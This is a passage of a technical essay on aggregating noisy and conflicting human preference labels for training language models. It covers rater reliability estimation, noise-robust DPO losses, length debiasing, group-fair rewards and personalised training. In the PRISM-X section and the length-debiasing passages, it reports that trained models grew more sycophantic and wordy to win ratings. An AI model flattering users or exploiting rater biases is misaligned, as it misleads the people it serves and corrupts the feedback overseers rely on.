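Voting cannot correct a bias that raters share. Suppose length misleads raters on 20% of pairs. On those pairs, each rater picks the worse answer 80% of the time, and on the rest, each picks the better answer 89% of the time. Their average accuracy is 75%, but a majority vote of five raters reaches only 80%, and adding more raters would not raise it further. If all the raters make exactly the same mistakes, the majority is right 75% of the time however many people vote.

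### Screening raters

Developers often look for careless raters with golden questions, which are comparisons whose right answer they already know. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) describes two models of carelessness. In one, a rater is either fully committed or choosing at random. In the other, commitment is a matter of degree, and a number θ between 0 and 1 multiplies the gap between the two answers' scores:

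P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−θ × (rA − rB)))

Golden questions are good at catching people who choose at random. With ten questions and a pass mark of eight, someone tossing a coin passes 5% of the time and a rater with 90% accuracy passes 93% of the time. A rater with 75% accuracy passes only about half the time, so the developer would exclude many raters whose judgements are still useful.

Half-committed raters are harder to detect. On a very easy question, with a score gap of 6, a rater with θ at 0.5 is right 95% of the time and a fully committed rater 99.8% of the time, so ten such questions are rarely enough to distinguish them. On a harder question, with a gap of 2, they are right 73% and 88% of the time. The difference is larger, but even a fully committed rater misses one question in eight.

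Attention checks, such as an instruction to pick the left-hand answer, show only whether the rater was reading at that moment. Repeated items reveal inconsistent judgements, but a rater who always picks the longer answer will pass every time, while a careful rater may fail when the answers are of similar quality. In calibration, raters judge practice items and then see the developer's own choices. This is useful when raters stand in for the developer, but they also learn the developer's mistakes. Dropping raters can change the labels as well as the error rate. In PluriHarms, filtering raters by consistency reportedly changed 18.6% of the majority verdicts.

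### Estimating reliability without an answer key

Raters' judgements of the same items contain information about who is reliable, even if nobody knows the right answers. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, worked out how to extract it for patient records, where several observers may record the same fact differently. Applied to comparisons, the method works like this:

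1. Take the majority vote as a first guess at the right answer to each pair.
2. For each rater, count how often they chose A and B when the guess was A, and how often when it was B. These rates form the rater's confusion matrix.
3. For each pair, calculate the probability that A is right. Start from how often A is right overall, multiply by the rate at which each rater makes the choice they made when A is right, do the same for B, and rescale the two results to add up to one.
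4. Recount the rates in step 2, with each pair now counting partly towards A and partly towards B according to those probabilities. Repeat until the figures stop changing.

For example, three raters judge 100 pairs and all agree on 60. Rater 1 disagrees with the other two on 5 pairs, rater 2 on 10 and rater 3 on 25. For simplicity, assume that A and B are the correct answer equally often and that each rater is equally accurate in either case.

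| | Agreement with the majority | Estimated reliability after one round | Final estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 95% | 95% | 98% |
| Rater 2 | 90% | 89% | 86% |
| Rater 3 | 75% | 72% | 71% |

By the end, the method has overturned some majority votes. On the 5 pairs where rater 1 disagrees with both other raters, it gives a 79% probability that rater 1 is right.

Under the same assumptions, a vote from a rater with reliability n adds log(n / (1 − n)) to the log-odds of the chosen answer. A rater with reliability 0.9 adds 2.20, and one with reliability 0.6 adds 0.41. If one 0.9 rater disagrees with five 0.6 raters, the single vote outweighs the other five, which add up to 2.03, but the probability that the 0.9 rater is right is only 54%.

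The method infers reliability from consensus, so it penalises a minority that is right. Suppose four raters always pick the longer answer, a fifth always picks the better one, and the longer answer is better in half the pairs. The four always match the majority, so their estimated reliability is 100%. The fifth matches it half the time, as someone choosing at random would, and gets no weight. If the longer answer were better in only 30% of pairs, the method would count the fifth rater's votes against the answers they chose. More judgements from the same people would not help, because the method assumes that raters err independently, but these four make the same errors. Golden questions could reveal the problem if someone has checked their answers separately and the shorter answer is right in many of them.

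### Reliability in the Bradley-Terry model

A reward model learns from scores rather than from a fixed right answer for each pair. Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, gave each rater a reliability n and adjusted the Bradley-Terry model to match. If s is the ordinary Bradley-Terry probability that A beats B, then

P(this rater picks A) = n × s + (1 − n) × (1 − s)

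When n is 1, this is the ordinary model. When n is 0.5, the probability is 50% whatever the scores are, so the rater's choices don't affect training. When n is 0, the rater has the labels backwards, perhaps from misreading the instructions, and the model in effect reverses every choice.

The formula also limits the effect of a single odd judgement. Suppose the scores give A a 95% chance and the rater picks B. Ordinary training would push the scores towards B with a force of 0.95. If n is 0.9, the force falls to 0.27, because a slip is now the more likely explanation. The same discount applies when the rater is right and the scores are wrong, so training corrects them more slowly.

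Using a single n for each rater assumes that they make mistakes as often on easy pairs as on hard ones, and that they are as reliable on poetry as on code. Multiplying the score gap by θ, as in the model of partial commitment, puts more of the errors on close pairs. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) discusses an ambiguity that affects both versions. Reversing all the scores and treating every good rater as one who usually picks the worse answer gives exactly the same probabilities, but a policy trained on the reversed scores would learn to give the worst answers. Chen and colleagues avoid this by starting every rater at n = 1, which works if most raters do better than guessing. If many don't, they suggest using golden questions to set the starting values. They also propose making these questions from pairs that more than ten people have judged with at least 90% agreement, but this would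 bring back any bias those people share.

They used the reliabilities to decide which rater should judge which pair next, and reached 90% of the best accuracy for 3% of the labelling cost. But they ranked a fixed list of items, whereas a reward model must also score answers that nobody has judged.

### Reliability-guided training

*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, ICML 2026) applied these ideas to language models. Its method, Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization (RGPO), starts with Dawid and Skene's procedure and three possible labels: A is better, B is better, or a tie. It then drops the pairs for which a tie is the most probable label.

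It weights the remaining pairs by how far the raters agreed. If P is the share of raters choosing A, with each rater counted in proportion to their estimated reliability and ties left out, then

consistency = 1 + P × log₂P + (1 − P) × log₂(1 − P)

weight = (1 + tanh(consistency / λ)) / 2

where λ sets how steeply the weight rises. The weight multiplies the pair's DPO loss. With λ at 1, a unanimous pair gets a weight of 0.88, a three-to-one split among equally reliable raters 0.59, and an even split 0.50. Contested pairs therefore still count for more than half as much as unanimous ones. Harsher discounting did not work. When Huang and colleagues used the consistency score itself as the weight, Llama-3-8B did no better than with ordinary DPO.

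RGPO was tested with DPO and two related methods, SimPO and IPO. An AI judge compared the trained models' answers with GPT-4's on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark that can adjust the win rate for answer length.

| Data | Method | Llama-3-8B, without and with RGPO | Qwen2.5-7B, without and with RGPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | DPO | 35.6%, 38.3% | 50.8%, 52.0% |
| MultiPref | SimPO | 60.5%, 63.3% | 73.1%, 80.1% |
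| MultiPref | IPO | 42.0%, 42.9% | 54.6%, 55.8% |
| HelpSteer2 | DPO | 28.8%, 31.8% | 44.3%, 46.4% |
| HelpSteer2 | SimPO | 28.6%, 40.3% | 31.0%, 38.5% |
| HelpSteer2 | IPO | 38.7%, 38.8% | 47.6%, 48.2% |

RGPO raised 32 of 36 scores, 15 of them significantly, when unadjusted win rates and results on a harder benchmark, Arena-Hard, are included. Ten of those 15 gains involved SimPO, which had performed very poorly on HelpSteer2. There, SimPO had lowered Llama's unadjusted win rate from 31.6% before training to 12.3%, and RGPO raised it only to 25.6%.

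The results are encouraging, but they don't show that knowing which raters are reliable caused the improvement. RGPO labelled 29% of MultiPref pairs as ties, compared with 12% under a simple average, so it trained on fewer contested pairs. Estimating reliability and dropping ties raised Llama's adjusted win rate with DPO from 35.6% to 37.5%, and weighting added another 0.8 points. Dropping the pairs on which raters felt least confident gave a win rate of 36.1%. A more direct test would assign every rater the same reliability and drop as many pairs as RGPO does.

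HelpSteer2 gives another reason for doubt, because it does not identify its raters. Huang and colleagues treated the first judgement listed for each item as one rater's, the second as another's, and so on up to six, although about 1,000 people supplied the data. They found that scores differed systematically between positions, which they take as a useful signal. But every item had at least three judgements and only some had more, so the later positions may contain a higher proportion of difficult items. If RGPO helps even when its "raters" do not correspond to real people, dropping contested pairs may explain most of the benefit.

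Cleaning can also target the causes of bad labels. Yeh and colleagues built an automatic cleaning method based on their six sources of unreliability. GPT-4 judged the model trained on the cleaned data at least as good as one trained on the original data 77% of the time.

### A loss that allows for errors

Sometimes a developer knows roughly how many labels are wrong but not which ones, and has only one judgement per pair. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, derived a loss for this situation. They assumed that each label was reversed with probability e, and constructed the loss so that its average over these reversals equals the loss on the true labels.

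Try a mixture of two losses, a × loss(label) + b × loss(flipped label). The recorded label is true with probability 1 − e, so on average the true label's loss gets a weight of (1 − e)a + eb, which must equal 1. The wrong label's loss gets a weight of ea + (1 − e)b, which must equal 0. Solving the two equations gives

corrected loss = [(1 − e) × loss(label) − e × loss(flipped label)] / (1 − 2e)

If answers A and B score 1.0 and 0.4, the ordinary loss is 0.44 when the rater picks A and 1.04 when they pick B. With e at 20%, the corrected losses are 0.24 and 1.24. If A is the true label, the corrected loss averages 0.8 × 0.24 + 0.2 × 1.24 = 0.44, the same as the ordinary loss without errors. The corrected loss is therefore unbiased, meaning that it is correct on average. The correction increases the effect of every label on training, including the wrong ones, and depends on right labels outnumbering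 wrong ones.

With enough data, the correction undoes the shrinkage that random errors cause:

true share = (recorded share − e) / (1 − 2e)

If 90% of raters prefer response A but slips reduce the recorded share to 74%, correcting with the true slip rate, e = 20%, restores the 90%. Assuming a rate of 10% gives only 80%. Assuming 30% gives 110%, which is impossible, and training would push the two responses' scores apart without limit. The scores can also diverge in this way with the correct e if the model is flexible enough to memorise each pair, because a single label then counts as a recorded share of 100%.

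The correction changes the size of the gap between A and B but never which one is ahead, so it cannot repair an order that errors have reversed. In the earlier example, errors in judging A, a highly technical answer, cut its win rate against a third answer from 90% to 74%, below B's 80%. Correcting both figures with the average error rate of 10% gives 80% for A and 87.5% for B, so B is still ahead.

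In *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026) show the same limitation in simulations. They measured the angle between the learned and true preference directions, averaged over error rates from 10% to 40%.

| Training method | Angle, random errors | Angle, errors tied to a feature |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 0.383 | 0.591 |
| Corrected loss | 0.383 | 0.592 |
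| Luo's method | 0.378 | 0.566 |
| Ordinary loss on error-free labels | 0.150 | 0.153 |

The corrected loss estimated the strength of preferences better but left their direction unchanged. On labels with no errors, it was less accurate than the ordinary loss, with an overall estimation error of 0.445 compared with 0.162.

Real error rates probably vary by item. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) assumes that reversals are more likely on close pairs, which it describes as more realistic than a uniform rate. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) lets the error rate e depend on the item's features. This would correct the example with the technical answer if the developer knew how technicality affects slips. But raters may also dislike technical answers, and the developer cannot distinguish dislike from slips using a single set of choices.

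Chowdhury and colleagues first tested their loss on an easy task, writing positive film reviews, with 40% of the labels reversed. An automatic scorer gave the resulting reviews an average of 0.99 out of 1, the same as training on error-free labels, while ordinary DPO scored 0.88. On Anthropic's helpful-harmless data, whose true error rate is unknown, they tried four values of e, the assumed error rate, and chose 10% because it best predicted held-out human labels. With Llama-2-7B, the corrected loss improved the win rate by 51% relative to the starting model, compared with 46% for ordinary DPO. The choice of 10% doesn't measure how many labels are wrong. That rate would be about 25% if all the disagreement between crowdworkers and Anthropic's researchers came from independent errors.

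### Finding individual wrong labels

Luo and colleagues estimate the reliability of each comparison instead of each rater. Their method, RW-DPO, uses the same formula as the rater version, with a weight w in place of n. It first trains a model by ordinary DPO with every w at 1, then lowers w for labels that strongly conflict with the model's predictions, retrains, and repeats. A penalty on lowering w keeps most comparisons at full weight.

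There is a limit to what any such method can find. Suppose the true scores are known, and a label is as likely to be reversed as not. The best possible guess about whether it is reversed will still be wrong with probability

1 / (1 + exp(score gap))

which is 27% for a gap of 1 and 5% for a gap of 3. Reversed labels on close pairs are therefore largely undetectable from a single judgement.

One team reversed some of the labels in about 20,000 comparisons from UltraFeedback and trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on the altered data. A reward model then compared its answers with those of a model trained by ordinary DPO on the original labels. The team also tested the method from *PLC-DPO* (2026), which estimates how likely each pair is to be correctly labelled, reversed or tied.

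| Training method | 0% reversed | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 50.0% | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% |
| Corrected loss, given the true rate | | 49.4% | 46.6% | 40.0% |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8% | 53.7% | 54.2% | 54.0% |
| RW-DPO | 52.8% | 53.4% | 53.7% | 55.1% |

The two newer methods, RW-DPO and PLC-DPO, kept their win rates up as more labels were reversed, and both clearly beat the corrected loss. But they can't have done so mainly by finding the reversed labels. RW-DPO lowered the weight of only 30% of these, along with 11% to 13% of the correct ones. PLC-DPO's corrections were no more likely to fall on reversed labels than on correct ones, yet its average win rate was almost the same as RW-DPO's. Both methods also beat ordinary DPO when no labels had been reversed. They may be correcting errors already in UltraFeedback, or helping in some other way, such as by stopping the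 model from fitting difficult pairs too closely. Despite their higher win rates, both were slightly less accurate at predicting the original labels.

A developer who cannot find the wrong labels can instead make the policy more cautious. Yan and colleagues gave a reward model several outputs, each with a score and an uncertainty. They trained the policy on a weighted mix of the score from the least uncertain output and the result under the least favourable output. This discourages answers that only some outputs score highly. But all the outputs are trained on the same judgements, so a bias that raters share is likely to appear in every one.

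### Separating length from quality

A developer who knows what the bias is can try to remove it directly. If raters favour long answers, the simplest way is to subtract a fixed amount from the reward for every token. *ODIN* (2024), an early and more elaborate attempt, trains a reward model to give each answer a quality score and a length score, whose sum must predict raters' choices. Extra terms in the loss push the length score to follow the number of tokens and push the quality score's correlation with length towards zero. The developer then discards the length score and trains the policy on the quality score alone.

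The study used 22,065 human comparisons from OpenAssistant, a public dataset. The rank correlation between reward and length fell from 0.42 to 0.01, with little loss of accuracy.

| Test pairs | Ordinary reward model | ODIN's quality score |
|---|---|---|
| All | 70.1% | 69.2% |
| Raters chose the longer answer | 86.8% | 82.4% |
| Raters chose the shorter answer | 39.3% | 45.4% |

The quality score still favoured long answers more than people did. Raters chose the longer answer in 66% of the test pairs. Together with the accuracies in the table, that share implies that the ordinary reward model chose it in about 78% of pairs and ODIN in about 73%. The researchers removed the correlation with length across answers to many different prompts, which probably left some preference for length among answers to the same prompt.

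Eight students compared answers from models matched for average length, so that neither model could win just by writing more, and preferred those from the policies trained with ODIN. The test used only 60 prompts per comparison and an outdated 7-billion-parameter model, so it is better evidence that the approach works than of how large the gain is.

Regression offers a correction that works within each pair:

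log-odds of choosing A = quality gap + b × length gap

The developer estimates b together with the quality scores, then drops the length term. Chatbot Arena's style correction works this way. In the earlier example, B's length bonus of 0.8 outweighed A's real lead of 0.5, so removing the bonus puts A ahead.

But b may also include rater preferences that the developer wants to keep. Suppose answers that explain a drug's side effects are longer than those that don't, and raters score them 0.5 higher for the extra information and 0.3 higher because their length makes them seem thorough. A regression with no separate measure of the information attributes the whole 0.8 to length. Subtracting the 0.8 also removes the 0.5 for the information, so training no longer rewards the policy for mentioning side effects.

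To estimate the 0.3 alone, the developer could have an editor make answers longer or shorter without changing the facts, then ask raters to compare the versions. This tests only the features the developer thought of, and it would not have revealed the needless goodbyes of Meta's chatbot trained on heart reactions.

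## Keeping disagreement in the reward

Discounting careless raters and subtracting a length bonus make sense when one answer is better. On other questions, people who have read both answers carefully still prefer different ones. A developer who uses judgements as evidence about a community, or who gives raters the authority to decide, needs to preserve those differences during training and then choose how a single model should handle them.

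### Average, majority and worst-off

Suppose users ask a chatbot to explain a change in tax law. Of these users, 60% are accountants and 40% are filling in their first tax return. The benefit of each answer runs from 0 to 1.

| Answer | Accountants (60%) | First-time filers (40%) | Average benefit | Benefit to the worse-off group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: technical summary | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.46 | 0.1 |
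| B: every step spelled out | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 | 0.4 |
| C: summary with short explanations | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.6 |

A wins a majority vote because the accountants prefer it to both alternatives. An ordinary reward model also ranks A first if everyone always chooses the answer that benefits them more. Maximising the average benefit picks B, and maximising the benefit to the worse-off group picks C.

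More data would not settle which rule is right, since all three use the same table. But the rules need different information. A majority vote needs only comparisons. The average also requires knowing how much each answer benefits people, and the worst-off rule also requires knowing who belongs to which group.

### A mean and a spread for each answer

A distributional reward model gives each answer a range of scores. Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed two versions. In one, the network predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each answer, and the probability that a rater prefers A to B is

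P(A over B) = Φ((μA − μB) / √(σA² + σB²))

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal curve below x. Training then works as it does with Bradley-Terry. The other version assigns a probability to each of several evenly spaced scores. It can represent two opposed camps, which a normal curve would blur into one wide hump.

Suppose answer A has a mean score of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 2.0, while B has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The model predicts that 60% of raters prefer A, and a policy trained on the means would favour A. A cautious developer can instead train on a low quantile, such as the 1st percentile, which is μ − 2.33σ. This is −3.7 for A and −0.7 for B, so the policy would favour B.

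The spread is hard to learn from comparisons. Doubling every mean and every standard deviation leaves all the probabilities unchanged, and a single pair cannot show which of its two answers divides people. The model has to infer this from how similar answers fare against many others. Careless choices widen the spread just as real differences of opinion do.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the idea on Anthropic's mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness judgements. Differences between answers explained 89% of the variance in predicted scores when the normal-curve model was trained on helpfulness alone and 77% when it was trained on harmlessness alone, but only 53% when it was trained on the mixture. The lower percentage for the mixture showed that the model's input was missing something.

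| Reward model trained on both standards | Jailbreaks where the harmful answer scored higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Normal curve, ordinary use | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Normal curve, lowest 1% | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Spaced scores, ordinary use | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Spaced scores, lowest 1% | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The benefit came entirely from using the spread cautiously. Without that caution, both distributional models did worse on jailbreaks than the ordinary model. Caution suits this test because an answer that is excellent by one standard and dangerous by the other should lose. For poems or jokes, the same caution would favour inoffensive answers.

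### Protecting the worst-served group

A low quantile protects whoever likes an answer least, and those may be different people on every prompt. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, aim to protect the same group throughout training. The developer chooses the number of groups, and the method then works as follows:

1. Start with one reward model per group.
2. Assign each rater to the reward model that best predicts all of that rater's choices.
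3. Retrain each reward model on its own raters, and repeat step 2 until the assignments settle.
4. Train the policy in rounds. In each round, find the group whose reward model gives the current policy the lowest average score, and update the policy to raise that score.

In a small test with GPT-2, 80% of the comparisons favoured positive film reviews and 20% favoured short ones. Ordinary RLHF produced positive reviews but did not satisfy the preference for short ones, while MaxMin-RLHF satisfied both. These preferences were easy to reconcile, because a review can be both short and positive.

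For a larger test, GPT-4 imitated two groups of raters with different tastes. An ordinary reward model soon stopped representing the smaller group.

| Majority to minority | Accuracy for the majority | Accuracy for the minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2 to 1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6 to 1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10 to 1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

The clustering step assigned every simulated rater to the correct group after four rounds, but the raters were played by GPT-4 following written descriptions, and it is probably far more consistent than a person. On one of three datasets, the MaxMin policy beat the starting model 57.5% of the time by one group's standards and 60.0% by the other's. Pooled training with a 10 to 1 ratio between the groups reached 55.1% and 45.1%. But MaxMin appears to have trained on groups of equal size, so the fairer comparison is with pooled training at 1 to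 1, which reached 56.0% and 52.0%. With 50 test prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about seven percentage points.

Small groups are the ones that most need protection, and the method serves them poorly. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, repeated the film-review test with smaller minorities and found that MaxMin needed a minority share of about 20% to approach parity. A reward model that trains only on a small group's judgements has too little data. Their alternative learns a few traits of answers from everyone's judgements, and gives each group its own weights:

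score for group u = w₁ × trait 1 + w₂ × trait 2 + … + wK × trait K

Only K weights then have to be estimated from a small group's data. Reported win rates are up to 20% higher than MaxMin's. Sharing should help less when a minority cares about a trait that nobody else's choices reveal, because it can be learned only from the minority's own data.

Comparing scores between groups is also a problem because Bradley-Terry scores have no fixed zero. In the tax example, adding 0.6 to all the first-time filers' scores would fit their comparisons equally well, but A would then score 0.7 for both groups, and the worst-off rule would switch from C to A. Measuring each group's gain over the starting model removes this arbitrary constant, but the groups' scales may still differ. Mukherjee and colleagues show that, in their setting, the group with the lowest reward is the one whose ideal policy is least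 decisive. Random rating errors also shrink the differences between a group's scores, so the method could wrongly identify a group of careless raters as the worst served.

The rule also ignores group size. If first-time filers were only 2% of users, it would still choose C over A, although C is 0.1 worse for each accountant and 0.5 better for each filer. That trade-off could be right for a safety warning but is harder to defend for the tone of a joke.

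### Weighting raters to match a population

A developer who prefers averages still has to decide whose average to use. If a group makes up 30% of the population but 10% of the raters, the developer can count each of its raters' judgements three times and everyone else's 0.78 times. A hundred raters weighted this way give an average only about as precise as 69 raters with equal weights would. The few raters who count three times may also not be typical of their group.

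Matching several characteristics at once is harder. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (Sana, Wu and Wells, 2026) uses the kind of lottery that selects citizens' assemblies. It draws only panels that meet quotas for ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age. Among such lotteries, the method picks the one that maximizes the smallest chance anyone has of being selected, then the second smallest, and so on.

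The team applied US quotas to 1,394 PRISM participants and trained Llama-3.1-8B in two ways. The "hard panel" draws 145 people by lottery and uses only their comparisons. The "soft panel" keeps everyone but weights each person by their chance of being drawn. The hard panel's training loss, averaged over all the panels the lottery could draw, equals the soft panel's.

GPT-5.2 tested the models by ranking their answers to 3,000 questions according to how well they fitted 75 principles. A broadly representative group of about 1,000 US adults had produced these principles.

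| Comparison | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Soft panel against unweighted training | 52.0% |
| Hard panel against unweighted training | 61.8% |
| Hard panel against PRISM's own US-representative sample | 57.6% |

Sana and colleagues credit demographic representation for these gains, but representation does not easily explain why the hard panel did so much better than the soft one, since both target the same population. The hard panel had only 5,737 comparisons, against 57,750 in the full data. Every model received the same number of updates, so training went through the panel's data about 20 times and the full data twice. The models ranked in the same order when the team shortened the hard panel's training, but the shorter run still made about 12 passes through the data.

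The study lacked the obvious control, a random panel of 145 people. It also drew only one panel, and just 56 of its members came from PRISM's US sample. Even the soft panel's two-point gain may have arisen because its weighting stops people who made many comparisons from counting for more, while the unweighted training let them.

### Group differences in the United States and Germany

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) ran the largest test of how to combine conflicting ratings, reported in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate 1,761 answers to prompts about gender. An uncensored model wrote the answers, sometimes after being told to respond as, for example, a believer in patriarchy or an empathetic person. Each participant rated five answers on five qualities, using a five-point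 scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". This produced 27,375 ratings, with about three people judging each answer. People rating the same answer on the same quality gave different scores in 85.3% of cases.

The study states that men rated answers 18% less toxic than women did, but that figure comes from an odds ratio of 0.82 and is easy to misread. If half of women agreed that an answer was toxic, about 45% of otherwise similar men would. The significant differences were:

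| Group and comparison | Quality | Odds ratio | Share agreeing if half the comparison group agrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men, against women | Toxic | 0.82 | 45% |
| Men, against women | Stereotyped | 0.79 | 44% |
| Conservatives, against liberals | Emotionally aware | 1.27 | 56% |
| Conservatives, against liberals | Sensitive and open | 1.28 | 56% |
| Black participants, against White | Emotionally aware | 1.44 | 59% |
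| Black participants, against White | Sensitive and open | 1.58 | 61% |
| Aged 51 to 60, against 18 to 30 | Helpful | 0.59 | 37% |

Americans and Germans did not differ significantly on any of the five qualities. Chance alone would produce three or four significant results in the analysis's 70 tests, but several of the results found are strong enough that chance is an unlikely explanation. Differences within groups were also large. For toxicity, alpha ranged from 0.33 among conservatives to 0.44 among Black participants.

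The researchers then fine-tuned seven models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on the ratings of one group at a time, and used GPT-4o-mini to score the results. On a toxicity scale from 0 to 1, models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower than those trained on men's. Emotional awareness scores were about 0.05 higher for models trained on liberal rather than conservative participants' ratings, and for models trained on White rather than Black participants' ratings. Conservative and Black participants may have rated by a different idea of emotional awareness from the one GPT-4o-mini applied, so this result does not show that their ratings make models less aware of emotions.

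### Five ways to combine the ratings

Ali and colleagues also combined the toxicity ratings in five ways and trained the seven models on each version. With about three raters per answer, the five methods leave very different amounts of training data. Ali and colleagues do not report the size of each training set, so the label counts below are estimates from the study's totals.

| Rule | Labels left, roughly | Fall in toxicity |
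|---|---|---|
| Keep every rating | 5,475 | 0.242 |
| Average, rounded to the nearest point | 1,761 | 0.229 |
| Most common rating, ties broken at random | 1,761 | 0.158 |
| One rater's rating | 1,761 | 0.146 |
| Only answers with full agreement | 260 | 0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by 53% more than majority voting, and the researchers conclude that disagreement is a useful signal. But averaging the ratings did nearly as well as keeping them all, which casts doubt on that interpretation because averaging, like majority voting, leaves one label per answer and no record of who disagreed.

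A more likely explanation is that majority voting discards information on a five-point scale. If three people rate an answer 1, 2 and 5, no rating has a majority and the rule picks one at random. The average, 2.7, rounds to 3 and reflects all three ratings. This would also explain why majority voting did barely better than using a single rater. Requiring full agreement did worst, but it probably left only about a seventh of the answers. The team would have had to train on equal numbers of labels to separate the effect of the rule from that of the amount of data.

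The comparison of rating scales has a similar flaw. Toxicity fell by 0.242 with five points, 0.225 with three and 0.198 with two, but every participant had used the five-point scale. The researchers merged its points to create the shorter scales and dropped neutral ratings from the two-point version. The results therefore show the loss from discarding detail after collecting it. People shown only two options might use them differently.

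Toxicity is also an odd measure of whether training has preserved a range of views, because a model could become less toxic by following the strictest raters and ignoring everyone else.

### Personalised training

In the tax example, a model that could tell accountants from first-time filers could give A to the accountants and B to the first-time filers. The average benefit would rise to 0.82, and no group would get less than 0.7. Many chatbots already try to do this by adding a user's details or past conversations to the prompt. With personalised training, the model instead learns a user's preferences from that user's judgements.

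One such method, P-DPO, gives each user ten artificial tokens, strings of numbers that go in front of the prompt. Each user's tokens are a weighted mixture of components that all users share, so the model can learn something about a person from few judgements. The loss combines two versions of DPO:

loss = α × DPO loss with the user's tokens + (1 − α) × DPO loss with generic tokens

The generic tokens serve people whom the model has not seen before.

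Researchers usually test such methods on simulated users. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, went back to real ones. In September 2025, 530 people from 52 countries returned about two years after rating answers for PRISM. Each person talked to four models without knowing which was which:

- the unmodified Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct
- the same model after ordinary DPO on everyone's PRISM ratings
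- the same model after P-DPO, using that participant's own tokens
- an 8- or 70-billion-parameter Llama model whose prompt contained the participant's demographic details, in some cases with a summary of their preferences

Participants held four conversations with each model: one on any subject, one on their values, one on a controversial matter and one on their emotional wellbeing. They chose the best of the four opening answers, talked to every model for at least two minutes in total, and then ranked and rated the conversations. They also said how much they would pay per week for each model.

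| Measure | Personalised training | Pooled training | Unmodified | Personalised prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening answer chosen | 31.8% | 28.5% | 22.0% | 17.7% |
| Rating out of 100, against unmodified | +5.78 | +4.33 | | −3.61 |
| Weekly payment, against unmodified | +$0.43 | +$0.33 | | −$0.22 |

Personalised training beat pooled training by only 1.46 points out of 100, a difference that was significant for ratings but not for final rankings. Pooled training, which used other people's judgements as well as the participant's own, accounted for about three quarters of the gain over the unmodified model. The poor result for prompting may not apply to current commercial chatbots, because the models tested were small and the prompts were simple.

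The 1.46-point gain may not all come from personal information either, because P-DPO also changes the training procedure. None of the four models used another participant's tokens, so the comparison doesn't show whether those would have produced the same gain without information about the individual.

### Longer and more flattering answers

Both trained models' opening answers averaged 355 characters, compared with 306 for the unmodified model. Each extra 100 characters multiplied an answer's odds of being chosen by 1.57. At that rate, the 49-character difference would multiply the odds by about 1.25, which is most of the pooled model's advantage of 1.31. Length can't explain the difference between personalised and pooled training, because the two models' opening answers were equally long on average. The personalised model kept a significant lead over the unmodified one after the researchers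 adjusted for length.

GPT-5.4 scored the conversations for other traits on a scale from 1 to 10. Compared with the other two models, the trained ones scored 0.50 points higher for sycophancy, 0.63 higher for acting like a friend and 0.46 higher for specificity. Participants rewarded all three traits. Each extra point of sycophancy was associated with a rating 2.25 points higher, after the researchers controlled for length and the other traits. If that link is causal, the added sycophancy raised ratings by about 1.1 points, nearly as much as personalisation did.

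The model a participant seemed to prefer also depended on how preference was measured. Ratings and offers to pay gave the same favourite 72% of the time. Behaviour, such as which model someone wrote to first, matched stated preferences much less often, at rates not far above the 25% expected by chance.

Kirk and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant. It ranked the models in roughly the same order as the participants had, but when shown a participant's actual conversations, it picked that person's favourite only 40% of the time and ranked pooled training above personalised training. Simulated users are therefore a poor way to measure gains this small.

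### What limits personalisation

One possible limit is the amount of data per person. PRISM yields about 41 comparisons per participant, many of them from the same screen. If a single comparison measured one of a person's tastes with a reliability of 0.01, then by the Spearman-Brown formula 40 comparisons would reach only 0.29, and it would take 400 to reach 0.80. The October 2026 analysis of PRISM found this kind of unreliability, as estimates of how much each person rewards length barely correlated between halves of the data.

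People's own inconsistency also limits how well their ratings can predict their preferences. When Kirk and colleagues turned each participant's ratings into a ranking, the top model matched the one that participant had explicitly ranked first only 68.8% of the time, even though both judgements came from the same session. Even a perfect prediction of someone's ratings would therefore often miss the model they ranked first.

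Finally, people may want much the same things from most answers. A model trained on pooled feedback can also learn which kinds of answer suit which prompts, a form of personalisation that needs no information about the user. But PRISM is a weak test of how much people's preferences overlap, because its models were told to keep answers below 50 words and answers from ordinary models seldom differ much in the values they express.

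The small gain is consistent with a combination of shared preferences and poor measurement. PRISM-X cannot separate the two, so the gain does not show that individual differences are unimportant. A better test would collect several hundred judgements from each person, repeat some of the comparisons, and offer answers that differ in substance.

### Whether a group's judgement should count as a vote

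Some questions, such as how freely a chatbot should joke about religion, have no answer that a developer could look up. Someone has to judge them, and unless developers choose raters deliberately, it will be whoever a contractor happened to recruit. Ali and colleagues warn that leaving such norms to small groups of developers risks excluding people whose views are already underrepresented.

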